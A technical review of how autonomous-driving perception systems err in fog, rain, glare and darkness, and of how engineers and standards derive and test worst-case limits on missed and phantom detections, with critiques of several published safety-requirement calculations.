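# Worst-case error testing of autonomous driving perception under weather, lighting and adversarial conditions

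## What perception systems do, how they err, and what "worst case" means

A perception system consists of the sensors and software that turn camera, lidar and radar data into a list of the objects, lanes and signs around a vehicle. Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use that list to steer and brake. Most of the list is produced by neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. These networks make more errors in fog, rain, snow, glare and darkness than in clear daylight, and people can also cause errors deliberately with altered signs, objects or lights. Worst-case error testing tries to find out how large these errors can get, which conditions cause them, and whether anyone can guarantee a limit. Vehicle engineers, statisticians, security researchers and mathematicians all work on the problem, but they do not all mean the same thing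 by "worst case".

### From a pedestrian to a braking decision

Suppose a man steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. The car's camera measures the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. Its lidar sends out laser pulses and measures distance by timing their reflections. Its radar measures distance with radio waves, and uses the shift in their frequency to measure how fast an object approaches or recedes.

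Several times a second, a neural network called the detector processes a batch of this data, called a frame. For each frame, it outputs a set of boxes, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers choose a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. If the threshold is 0.5 and the man's box scores 0.8, he is on the list for this frame.

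A second program, the tracker, links boxes from one frame to the next. It works out the man's speed and direction from his successive positions and can keep estimating where he is for a short time when the detector misses him. Planning software then predicts where he will be and chooses whether to brake. In the simplest version, it divides the gap to the object by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and the car brakes hard if that time falls below a threshold. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) uses a threshold of 1.2 seconds for a simulated emergency brake. At 40 km/h, a car travels about 13 metres in that time.

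### Errors and scores

A detector can miss a pedestrian, which is a false negative, or report one where there is only a shadow, which is a false positive. It can also detect a pedestrian but get their position, speed or class wrong. If it classifies the pedestrian as a signpost, for example, the planner will predict that they will stay still.

*TRIM* (2026), a study of how to monitor lidar detectors while they run, points out that a missed object is a silent failure because nothing in the planner's input shows that anything is absent. In an example from recorded traffic in *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), the detector missed a car parked partly in the lane, with a person standing at its open boot, and the planner kept the vehicle at the same speed. In another scene, an oversized bounding box around some distant vehicles led to unnecessary hard braking.

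Perception errors other than missed objects can also be dangerous. When Ganiuly and colleagues made their simulated car overestimate distances by 20%, it braked half a second late on average on the highway. When they inserted phantom obstacles, the car made an emergency stop in 41.8% of highway runs. These runs caused no collisions, but an emergency stop on a highway endangers the drivers behind.

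Two scores summarise misses and phantoms. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of reported objects that are real:

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

precision = hits / (hits + phantoms)

To count hits, testers need a rule for when a reported box matches a real object. A common rule uses intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) requires a value above 0.5. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) accept any box whose centre is within 2 metres of the real object's centre. Under their rule, a car reported 2.1 metres out of place counts as a miss, although they note that a planner could often cope with that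 error. Any miss rate therefore depends partly on the matching rule.

Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, since the software keeps more boxes, both correct and incorrect. Average precision (AP) removes the dependence on one threshold. Testers vary the threshold across its full range, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve; the mean over all classes is mAP. Kaul and colleagues' results on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, show the trade-off between recall and precision. A detector that fuses lidar and camera data found 60% of the cars and produced 3,440 phantom cars, while a lidar-only system found 70% and produced more than 36,000. Each phantom was counted once, however long it lasted.

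All of these scores count errors equally. Missing a car parked 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. To separate such cases, Kaul and colleagues calculated how hard the vehicle would have had to brake for each missed object and how much it would have slowed for each falsely detected one. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical event. Even the errors above the thresholds overstate the danger, because about 90% of the missed cars ranked as critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path. Most detector errors are therefore harmless, and counting errors is a poor way to assess the dangerous ones.

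### One missed frame, and a run of them

How dangerous an error is depends largely on how long it lasts. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) analyses a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h with a lidar detector running at 10 frames per second. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses. Until then it fills in the missing detections, and the car keeps braking. Once the track is lost, the car may stop braking and even accelerate, and in the worst case an interruption of 0.48 seconds, or five more frames, makes a crash unavoidable. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed frames. A single miss doesn't interrupt the braking, which is why *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) lets testers exclude an isolated missed frame if they can show that it is irrelevant to the driving task.

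The figure of fourteen is specific to that car, speed and tracker. Gaps were much more dangerous in the highway simulation by Ganiuly and colleagues, where 27.3% of runs ended in a collision when the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. The emergency braking system treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared, and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. Both studies show that gaps in detection matter, and *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) supports this with a third simulation. Once the detector was reporting the vehicle ahead about 75% of the time, reporting it more often prevented no further collisions. The length of the longest gap had a much stronger effect.

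How often long gaps occur depends on whether misses are independent. If they were, a good detector would almost never miss an object 14 frames in a row. But *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) starts from the observation that detectors can keep missing the same object, which limits what any tracker can repair. Salay and colleagues give a physical reason for this. Raindrops may disturb each frame at random, but a car whose surface reflects laser light poorly does so in every frame.

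### How an average hides the worst case

Take a detector with a recall of 98% in clear air and 50% in dense fog, and suppose that 2% of the pedestrians it meets are in dense fog. Its overall recall is

0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.97

Pedestrians in fog make up only 2% of the total but a third of all the misses, even though the drop is just one percentage point.

The distortion is far worse for runs of misses. If the figures are rates per frame and misses are, generously, assumed to be independent, the chance of missing nine given frames in a row, enough to lose the track in Salay's example, is about 5 in 10 quadrillion in clear air and 1 in 512 in fog. Weighted by how common fog is, the overall chance is roughly 4 in 100,000. An engineer who starts from the overall miss rate of 3% gets about 2 in 100 trillion, which is too low by a factor of around two billion.

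The case study by Salay and colleagues contains a milder version of this with real data. Crowded scenes made up 3.5% of their frames but contributed almost nine tenths of their upper estimate for dangerous runs of misses. The detector missed slightly fewer cars in the crowded frames than in the others (4.5% against 5.2%), but the estimate was high because they had only 67 crowded frames and had to allow a wide margin for chance. A rare condition can make a safety argument fail simply because there is too little data on it.

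### Four meanings of "worst case"

The *worst observed error* is the largest error found in a finite test, such as the longest run of missed frames in 10,000 recordings or the error caused by the most harmful sticker that a team of attackers managed to design. An engineer can use the recording to show that this failure can happen, but the error is not an upper limit, because another test may produce a larger one.

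To get the *worst-condition score*, testers sort the test data by condition, score each condition separately and report the lowest score. For the detector above it is 50%, so the engineer can say that recall was at least 50% in every condition tested. This is much more informative than the 97% average. But it is still an average over everyone in the fog, whether near or far, in pale coats or dark ones, and it doesn't cover any condition the testers left out.

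A *limit on the rate of dangerous failures* has the form "with 95% confidence, fewer than one such failure in so many hours of driving". Engineers derive this limit from a safety target for the whole vehicle. The claim allows for some dangerous failures, and it holds only if the test resembled the driving that follows. It is poorly suited to adversarial inputs, which are signs, objects, lights or signals that someone designs to make the network err, because the attacker decides how often they appear.

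A *proven bound* is a limit that the network's output cannot exceed for any input in a mathematically defined set, called the disturbance set. The set might contain every image made by changing each pixel of one photograph of a pedestrian by at most 1%. If the proof succeeds, it is certain that no image in the set makes the network miss the pedestrian. The proof cannot establish whether a photograph taken in real fog belongs to the set.

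These senses of "worst case" can't be ranked from weak to strong, because a detector can do well on one and badly on another. A detector with a proven bound for tiny pixel changes can still have a very poor worst-condition score in snow, and one that comfortably meets its required failure rate may still fail every time a particular sticker is present.

### Where the system is supposed to work

All four claims need a boundary, usually the operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) follows the engineering association SAE in defining an ODD as the operating conditions a driving system is designed for. An ODD might be motorways by day, without snow, at speeds below 95 km/h. The test envelope is the set of conditions, with their ranges, under which testers try the system, and it may be narrower than the ODD.

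Danger can arise inside the ODD with every part in working order. A camera with a clean lens and flawless software may still miss a pedestrian who stands in front of a low sun. The low sun is then a triggering condition: a circumstance that makes a system without any fault behave dangerously. Three standards divide up the ground:

- ISO 26262 covers faults, that is, hardware failures and design mistakes that make a vehicle's electronics malfunction.
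- ISO 21448 covers the limits of a design that is working as intended; ISO (2022) defines freedom from unreasonable risk of this kind as the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.
- ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both to AI components.

ISO/PAS 8800 offers principles for building a safety argument case by case. It sets no detailed product requirements, on the grounds that uses of AI in vehicles vary too much for that.

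Guidance from the University of York requires evidence that a vehicle detects when the conditions of its operational design domain (ODD) no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. Degradation detection meets part of this requirement by detecting when sensor data becomes too poor, then warning the driver or ending automated driving. However, it often relies on the same sensors it is checking. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) describes a hands-off driving feature whose perception software also judges whether the road qualifies. If the software wrongly approves the road, drivers let go of the wheel when they need to steer.

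False alarms are the other difficulty. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) compares several monitors that use weather, time of day and image quality to predict when a camera detector is about to fail. A neural-network monitor caught most of the dangerous misses but raised false alarms on 77% of the images, which would make the car nearly unusable. The paper's own monitor raised false alarms on 3% of the images but caught none of the dangerous misses. The test included only about a dozen dangerous misses, so the comparison is rough, but choosing an alarm threshold still seems to involve a real trade-off between catching failures and avoiding false alarms.

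### Who takes over

The response to a warning depends on the level of automation. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE, 2021) defines the standard scale, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2, called driver assistance, the system controls steering, speed or both, while the driver watches the road and must be ready to step in at any moment. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. A Level 3 system may ask a person in the car to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 or 5 system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop by itself. Driverless operation, in which nobody aboard drives or stands ready to, depends on this ability. Automatic emergency braking is not on the scale because it acts only for a moment, but it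 depends just as heavily on perception.

The same miss therefore has different consequences at different levels of automation. In a Level 2 car, an attentive driver may see the man on the road when the detector misses him, unless fog hides him from both. A driverless car has no driver to notice him, and a miss that raises no fault signal does not trigger the fallback.

Makers of Level 3 cars have mostly handled bad weather by not allowing the system to run in it. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the German systems worked only in good weather, on approved motorways and, until recently, at up to 60 km/h. Buyers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for a feature that regularly switched off. BMW is dropping its version from the 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS, while both companies focus on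 advanced Level 2 systems, which leave the driver responsible.

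## Analysis: from a vehicle safety target to a limit on perception errors

A manufacturer needs to decide how well its system must see in fog only if it allows the system to drive there. The usual way to set this requirement is to work down from a tolerable crash rate. An engineer estimates how often a perception error would lead to a crash, then calculates how many errors the perception system may make. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed practitioners who struggled to break requirements down and put numbers on them, and who often relied on scenarios and descriptions of the ODD instead.

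Three publications from 2025 carry the calculation through to a final number, for missed vehicles, lane markings and stop signs. Each contains at least one step that doesn't follow from the one before.

### Missed vehicles on a motorway

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, start from 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, or one in about 1.5 million hours, a figure derived from US accident rates. They link it to perception with a chain of probabilities:

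λ = Σ p(PL) × p(E | PL) × p(C | E) × p(S | C)

λ is the tolerable accident rate. PL is a performance limitation, such as a missed vehicle, and E is a situation in which that limitation is dangerous. C means that nobody averts the crash, and S that the crash does harm of the severity in question. The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over all limitations.

Yu and colleagues simplify the equation to make it usable. They leave out the planning software and the actuators because simulation can verify those parts thoroughly. They also leave out phantom objects, arguing that a car following their driving rule would respond to a phantom with little risk of collision. That argument is hard to reconcile with the phantom emergency stops in the highway simulation by Ganiuly and colleagues. With these omissions, the whole allowance goes to missed vehicles. But they also make a cautious simplification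 by setting the whole target against the first two factors, which treats every dangerous situation as unavoidable and harmful.

The driving rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formula for the smallest safe gap to the vehicle ahead. Yu and colleagues took pairs of vehicles from recorded motorway traffic, simulated a following car that obeys RSS, and hid the vehicle in front for a set time. The share of cases that ended in a collision, sorted by distance, gave them p(E | PL). For misses that last one second, they arrive at these limits:

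| Distance to the vehicle ahead | Permitted misses per hour | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 m | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 197,000 hours |
| 25–50 m | 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ | 170,000 hours |
| 50–75 m | 2.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 38,000 hours |
| 75–100 m | 8.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 12,000 hours |
| 100–125 m | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,800 hours |
| 125–150 m | 4.65 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,200 hours |
| 150–175 m | 7.48 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 hours |
| 175–200 m | 1.56 × 10⁻³ | 640 hours |

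Stricter limits at short range make sense, since plain recall does not account for distance. The exact split is less well supported, because many others would also meet the target, and Yu and colleagues chose the one that needs the least test driving. They also quote a figure of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for German motorways, and using it as the starting target would make every limit about 4.5 times stricter.

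The table doesn't include weather. If a car spends 2% of its hours in fog and makes all its allowed errors there, it could miss a vehicle at 25 to 50 metres once in every 3,400 hours of fog, instead of once in 170,000, and still meet the limit on the average.

A separate calculation covers vehicles that the system detects in the wrong place. A car at 130 km/h follows another at 80 km/h. The front car brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car reacts after 0.75 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². RSS requires a gap of 109.4 metres. If the perception system overestimates the gap, the rear car cannot stop in time and hits the front car. Yu and colleagues accept an impact at up to 50 km/h, which gives a maximum position error of 17 metres. This is close to the 16 metres or so that a car braking at 6 m/s² needs to lose its last 50 km/h. Misjudging the front car's speed by 10 km/h can also leave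 the rear car up to 17 metres short, so the limit on speed errors is 10 km/h.

The limits depend entirely on the choice of 50 km/h, which has no connection to the 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ at the top. Each limit also uses up the whole allowance by itself, so if the system makes both errors in the same scenario, the impact occurs at about 66 km/h.

Yu and colleagues end by testing a real tracking algorithm. They ran it on 5,793 recorded frames with 1,000 sets of simulated detector errors. In 65 of the sets the tracker missed an object in one frame, and in 12 sets in two frames. They report a miss rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ and conclude that the tracker meets the requirement, which was 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ for 25 to 50 metres.

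The check doesn't hold because it compares a miss rate per frame with a limit in events per hour, and even without the units the first number is more than 20 times the second. At ten frames per second, 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ per frame means about five missed frames every hour. (The stated counts give 89 misses in 5.8 million frames, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is about one missed frame every two hours.) The limit also covers only misses that last a full second, or ten frames in a row. The right check would count such runs, but 5,793 frames are less than ten minutes of driving. None of this invalidates the limits in the table, but nobody has yet shown that a tracker meets them.

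### Lane markings

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, build their chain at the University of York for a car that steers itself along the middle of its lane on a US highway, at 31 metres per second. A network finds the lane markings in the camera image, a tracker works out how far the car is from the lane centre, and a controller steers. The requirements run as follows:

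1. The car leaves the safe part of the road with a probability of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour, a rate far too low to confirm by driving.
2. The error in the car's sideways position does not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, except with a probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The tracker may extrapolate from old detections for at most 0.94 seconds.
3. The network classifies lane markings with an accuracy of at least 0.889.
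4. Its recall is above 0.910 and its precision above 0.995.

The other figures imply 100 frames per second, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car covers 44 metres. Including a duration in the requirement improves on using a miss rate alone. The problems start between the second and third steps.

Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that errors in neighbouring frames are correlated. They use what they call a conservative exponential growth model, in which the chance of failure rises by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame, and require the chance of 143 failures in a row to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This gives a maximum error rate of 0.027 per frame, or a minimum accuracy of 0.973.

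The study does not give the formula, but one reading reproduces the figure. In that reading, the model multiplies 143 probabilities, one per frame, each 1.05 times the last, and the product is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ when the first is 0.027. But from the 76th frame on these values exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability, and the last is about 27. If they are capped at 1, the same model allows an error rate of about 0.24, so the limit of 0.027 is strict only because of this mistake. The result also depends heavily on the factor of 1.05, for which the study reports no measurement. With a factor of 1.5, the corrected model would allow about 0.02.

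The units may also be inconsistent. The higher-level targets are probabilities per hour, and an hour contains about 2,500 separate stretches of 143 frames. If 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is also an hourly allowance, the limit for a single stretch should be thousands of times smaller.

Shahbeigi and colleagues derive 0.973 but adopt 0.889, which allows four times as many errors. They explain that they balanced the derived figure against safeguards elsewhere in the system and against validation results, and they call 0.889 a practical lower bound. They show no calculation for this adjustment. Engineers often relax a requirement on one part because another part compensates for it, and this can be legitimate. But the derivation then has to include the size of the compensation as a number, or the link to 10⁻⁸ is lost.

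The last two figures guarantee only the weaker requirement. On a road where there is always a marking to find, a detector with a recall of exactly 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 errs in about 9.4% of its decisions. Its accuracy is therefore about 0.906, which meets the 0.889 requirement but falls well short of 0.973. It would reach 0.973 only if markings were present in fewer than three frames out of ten. The same derivation also allows up to 79.8% of frames to contain no detection. That limit treats 94 frames as independent (0.798⁹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰), which is the assumption the growth model was meant to avoid.

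The 0.66 metre figure also changes from a maximum error to a limit on the mean squared error in the final requirements. A mean squared error can stay low even when some individual errors are large, and a value of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a root mean square error of 0.81 metres.

The treatment of weather is stronger. Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the whole ODD into "partial operational domains", such as sunshine or rain, and attach the requirements to each. If testers score each domain separately, this produces a requirement for the worst condition, which the table for missed vehicles lacks. They also set aside failures that a particular input triggers every time, arguing that no probability limit can cover them, so developers have to find and remove them.

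### Stop signs in 95% of frames

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, applies the new AI standard to a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. The example focuses on stop signs.

The top-level target is a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which Hawkins doesn't specify. Dividing it by the number of stop signs on those roads gives the permissible chance of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the planning software determine how many detections of a sign the car needs, and the braking distance on a bad road determines how early it needs them. Three safety requirements result:

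- The network detects a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it reports none in 99% of frames (the wording is awkward, but this is the natural reading).
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins then combines these into one requirement for the developers of the network, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs, and adds that this must hold over the following conditions:

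| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

An mAP of 0.90 doesn't guarantee detection in 95% of frames. Suppose a detector never reports a sign that isn't there but finds only 90% of the signs, however low the threshold. Its precision stays at 1 up to a recall of 0.90, so the area under its precision-recall curve, which is its score, is 0.90, yet it fails the 95% requirement. The detection rate can be even lower for distant signs, which the car has to detect to have time to stop gently. If 80% of the signs in the test images are close and the detector finds all of them, it can miss half of the distant ones and still score 0.90.

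Hawkins acknowledges that someone must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all three safety requirements, and sketches how to do this for position errors. The example doesn't include that justification. It doesn't need to, because it only illustrates a process, but a developer who copied the 0.90 would have no argument for it. It would be simpler to keep the 95% and measure it directly for each band of distance.

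The table has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins asks for data on "each viable combination", which excludes some of these. The data set in the example has about 52,000 images from German roads in 43 classes of sign. Divided evenly, that is about 1,200 images per class, or fewer than one stop sign per combination, even before a fifth of the images are set aside for internal testing. Heavy rain was too rare in the recordings, so the developers in the example add synthetic images. They create fog with simple mathematical models, and rain and glare with generative AI. It is unclear whether the network must reach 0.90 in every combination or only over all of them together. In the second case, good results in clear weather could make up for a failure in fog.

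Fog has its own test because Hawkins considers it especially hard for this camera. The test is meant to show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. Using a tool that combines testing with formal verification, testers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images to find the level at which the mAP drops below 0.90. The chosen network's mAP stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

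This locates a breaking point, which is more useful than a single score. But the example doesn't give the visibility in metres for a haze of 0.5, say whether that counts as low, medium or high fog in the table, or report any measurement of human drivers. If the network fails before "high", it fails the requirement. Hawkins mentions the option of renegotiating the requirement so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog, which would narrow the ODD to what the network can handle.

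### When frames fail together

The stop-sign requirement, like every limit stated as a share of frames, also fails to distinguish occasional misses of every sign from a complete failure to detect one. A network that detects stop signs in 95% of frames may miss each sign now and then, and the car still stops at all of them. But it may instead detect 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never detect the twentieth, so the car drives past that one without stopping.

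Assume that a car gets ten frames in which to notice a pedestrian and misses him in each with a probability of 5%. If the frames are independent, the chance of missing all ten is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³

If fog hides the pedestrian in every frame in 2% of encounters, and the detector misses about 3% of frames at random in the other 98%, the overall miss rate is still 5%. But the chance of missing all ten frames is now 2%, which is 200 billion times higher than if misses were independent. Even if fog hid only one pedestrian in a million, the chance would still be ten million times higher. With a common cause like this, improving the detector in clear air hardly changes the result, and adding a second sensor helps only to the extent that it still works in fog.

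Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, used real recordings to test whether a cut-off for accepting lidar detections that works in one condition, such as clear weather, still works in another, such as rain. Each detector consists of four networks and discards a detected car when the networks disagree too much or are not confident enough. The cut-off works if it keeps the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below a limit.

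Treating every frame as an independent piece of evidence gave a definite answer in 168 of 240 comparisons, but treating each continuous recording as one piece gave a definite answer in only 5. The second count is the right one, because consecutive frames show the same cars on the same road in the same weather. For a limit of 1%, a definite pass needs at least about 300 independent recordings. The rain data taken from nuScenes consisted of 24 daytime scenes, with 9 to 12 available for each half of the procedure.

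The frame counts are still weak evidence that rain increases the share of wrong detections. With a cut-off chosen in clear weather to meet a 10% limit, that share rose from 9% in clear scenes to 17% in rain. The two sets of scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause. Patel and Jung also found that the cut-offs that met a 1% limit after conditions changed discarded at least 71% of the correct detections. A system can meet a limit on false detections by reporting very little, so such a limit is useful only when combined with a limit on misses.

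One remedy is to write the requirement for sequences of frames from the start. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for a simulated emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians. Its detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of five-frame sequences, it may also miss any given pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame. The second rule is much stricter. If misses were independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate would pass in only about 96% of sequences, and it would need a miss rate of about 3.3% to reach 99%. A detector could still meet this rule while missing a pedestrian in all five frames in 1% of sequences.

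SMIRK's developers adopted the main accuracy threshold of 93% from an example in published guidance, adapted others from earlier studies, and then checked that their system could meet them. They didn't derive these numbers from a crash rate, but they did consider consequences. They allowed phantoms in no more than 0.1% of images because a driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can do nothing about sudden braking for a phantom. That argument depends on the driver being able to see the pedestrian, and the SMIRK case covers only clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. In fog, the limit on misses would need a new justification.

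### The probabilities in ISO 21448

The equation that Yu and colleagues use is modelled on one in an annex to ISO 21448. The first factor in the annex's version is the rate of a hazardous behaviour, such as failing to brake, instead of a performance limitation. An engineer who knows the other three factors from field data can solve for the tolerable rate of the behaviour. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) argue in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that this approach is wrong in three ways.

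Their most technical complaint is that each factor depends only on the one before it, when it should depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose, as an invented example, that people avert 90% of dangerous situations in clear air but only 20% in fog, and that 2% of such situations arise in fog. Field data will then show that about 11% of dangerous situations end in a crash. But if half of this car's failures to brake happen in fog, 45% of those failures will end in a crash. An engineer who uses the 11% figure will therefore allow about four times as many failures to brake as the safety target permits.

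Putze and colleagues also object that the annex considers one hazardous behaviour at a time, although several can lead to the same harm. In their example, ice sheets slide off a lorry. A self-driving car behind it might be following too closely because it failed to detect the ice, or it might swerve badly when the ice falls. Either behaviour can end with ice hitting the car, so the two have to share one allowance.

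Finally, the field data may not apply to the car in question. How often a car follows a lorry depends on its routes and on where its maker allows automated driving. A system that works only in traffic jams will encounter more lorries than the average driver does.

They propose a sum instead:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(harm | E, B, T)

T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour and E a hazardous event, and the sum covers every known combination of the three. This is a clear improvement for perception in bad weather, because good performance in sunshine can't hide poor performance in fog. Fog has its own terms, with one factor for how often it occurs and another for how often the car behaves hazardously in it.

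The standard can be partly defended, because the annex is an informative example with artificial values and ISO 21448 doesn't oblige anyone to quantify risk. Yu and colleagues reply more directly. They add up the contributions of different limitations, and note that treating these as mutually exclusive can only overstate the risk. They also criticise Putze and colleagues for not saying where the probabilities should come from, and estimate one of them from recorded traffic. Their equation keeps the shortened conditions, but the objection to the last two factors matters little for their limits on missed vehicles, because they in effect set both factors to 1 in that calculation.

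Putze and colleagues concede that obtaining the probabilities is a task for future research. Their inequality is also limited by their stated assumption that harm arises only from combinations someone has already identified. The sum therefore omits any harm caused by, for example, a kind of glare that no engineer thought of.

### Requiring what a human can see

An alternative approach doesn't use crash rates. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that if a change to an image doesn't affect a human's judgement, it shouldn't affect the machine's either. Engineers then have to measure how much change humans tolerate.

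Hu and colleagues did this with about 2,000 people online. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds and had to say whether it showed a car. Some images were unaltered, and others had one of eight alterations, including frost, blur, low contrast and changed brightness. To compare different kinds of alteration, they measured visual change on a scale from 0, for no visible loss, to 1, based on a standard measure of image quality. They then looked for the point on the scale where human performance dropped significantly.

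For frost that point was 0.84. The first requirement is that a machine be at least as accurate on images with frost up to 0.84 as on the originals. The second, which can be checked without correct labels, is that its answers stay the same under frost up to 0.91. Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some came close, such as ResNet50, a widely used network whose accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.1% under frost. On a set of much smaller images, another model's accuracy fell further, from 99.4% to 91.3%, when the contrast changed.

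The approach determines how far a test should go, which the derivations from crash rates leave open. The table for stop signs doesn't define its "high" fog level, whereas human vision gives a measured end point. The approach would also make the haze test's comparison with a competent driver more specific. The data are fairly cheap to collect, and within one set of images the thresholds barely changed when Hu and colleagues recalculated them from random subsets. But the thresholds don't carry over to other kinds of images. For the small images, the limit for frost was 0.61.

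It has serious weaknesses as a safety requirement. It compares a machine's accuracy on altered images with its own accuracy on the originals, so a poor classifier can pass. Hu and colleagues give the example of a network that satisfies the requirement while classifying only a third of the originals and a third of the altered images correctly. The requirement also averages over the whole tolerated range, so good results for light frost can offset poor ones for heavy frost. The experiments tested only "car or not" classification, without distances or changes over time, and the eight alterations did not include fog, rain or snow.

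A more serious objection is that a requirement based on human vision can set a minimum only in conditions where people see well. In dense fog, people can't see a pedestrian, so a moving car could meet the requirement without detecting one. In such conditions, the designer has to rely on other sensors, slow the car down or end automated driving.

### Starting from the stopping distance or from failures

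*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) derives a requirement from stopping distance. The perception system must reach a stable confidence in an object before the car is within its stopping distance of that object. Each approach to an object either passes or fails this test. Requiring stable confidence also directly addresses flickering detections, since a sudden loss of confidence could make the car release the brake.

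The study treats the stopping distance as fixed, which keeps its experiments comparable. On a real road, rain lengthens the stopping distance and reduces how far the camera can see. At 40 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 19 metres to stop. If a slippery surface halves the deceleration, it needs about 29 metres. A limit on detection distance set for dry roads is therefore too lenient for wet ones, even if the detector's performance doesn't change.

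*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) works in the opposite direction, deriving requirements from observed failures. Its experiments vary one property at a time (pedestrian size, clothing, weather) for an off-the-shelf detector from the same family as SMIRK's. In 50% fog, with five runs for each type of pedestrian, the detector consistently missed children and sometimes detected adults late. A requirement that refers only to "pedestrians" would average over the two groups, so this failure is a reason to set a separate limit for children. These runs can't be used to choose the value of that limit, because the detector was already unreliable for both groups in the baseline runs and it is impossible to tell how many misses the fog caused.

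## Standards and regulations: which weather and lighting conditions a test must include

The 50% fog in *From Failure to Alignment* and the haze level of 0.5 in the stop-sign example are software settings, so a test track with a fog machine couldn't reproduce them and a regulator couldn't write them into a rule. A usable test condition needs a physical measure, which for fog is visibility.

### What weather and light do to the sensors

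Fog consists of water droplets about a hundredth of a millimetre across. They scatter light from an object out of the camera's line of sight and scatter other light into it, so the object fades into a grey background. Its contrast falls exponentially with distance:

C(d) = C₀ × e^(−βd)

C₀ is the contrast seen from close up, d is the distance, and β increases with the density of the fog. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If visibility is 50 metres, β is 0.06 per metre and 0.8% of the contrast remains at 80 metres.

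Small changes in fog can greatly reduce the contrast that reaches a camera. For a pedestrian 40 metres ahead of the car, 30% of the contrast reaches the camera when visibility is 100 metres, 9% when it is 50 metres, and less than 1% when it is 25 metres. A detector could work well in "light" fog and fail completely in "heavy" fog, and testing only those two levels would not show the visibility at which it stopped working.

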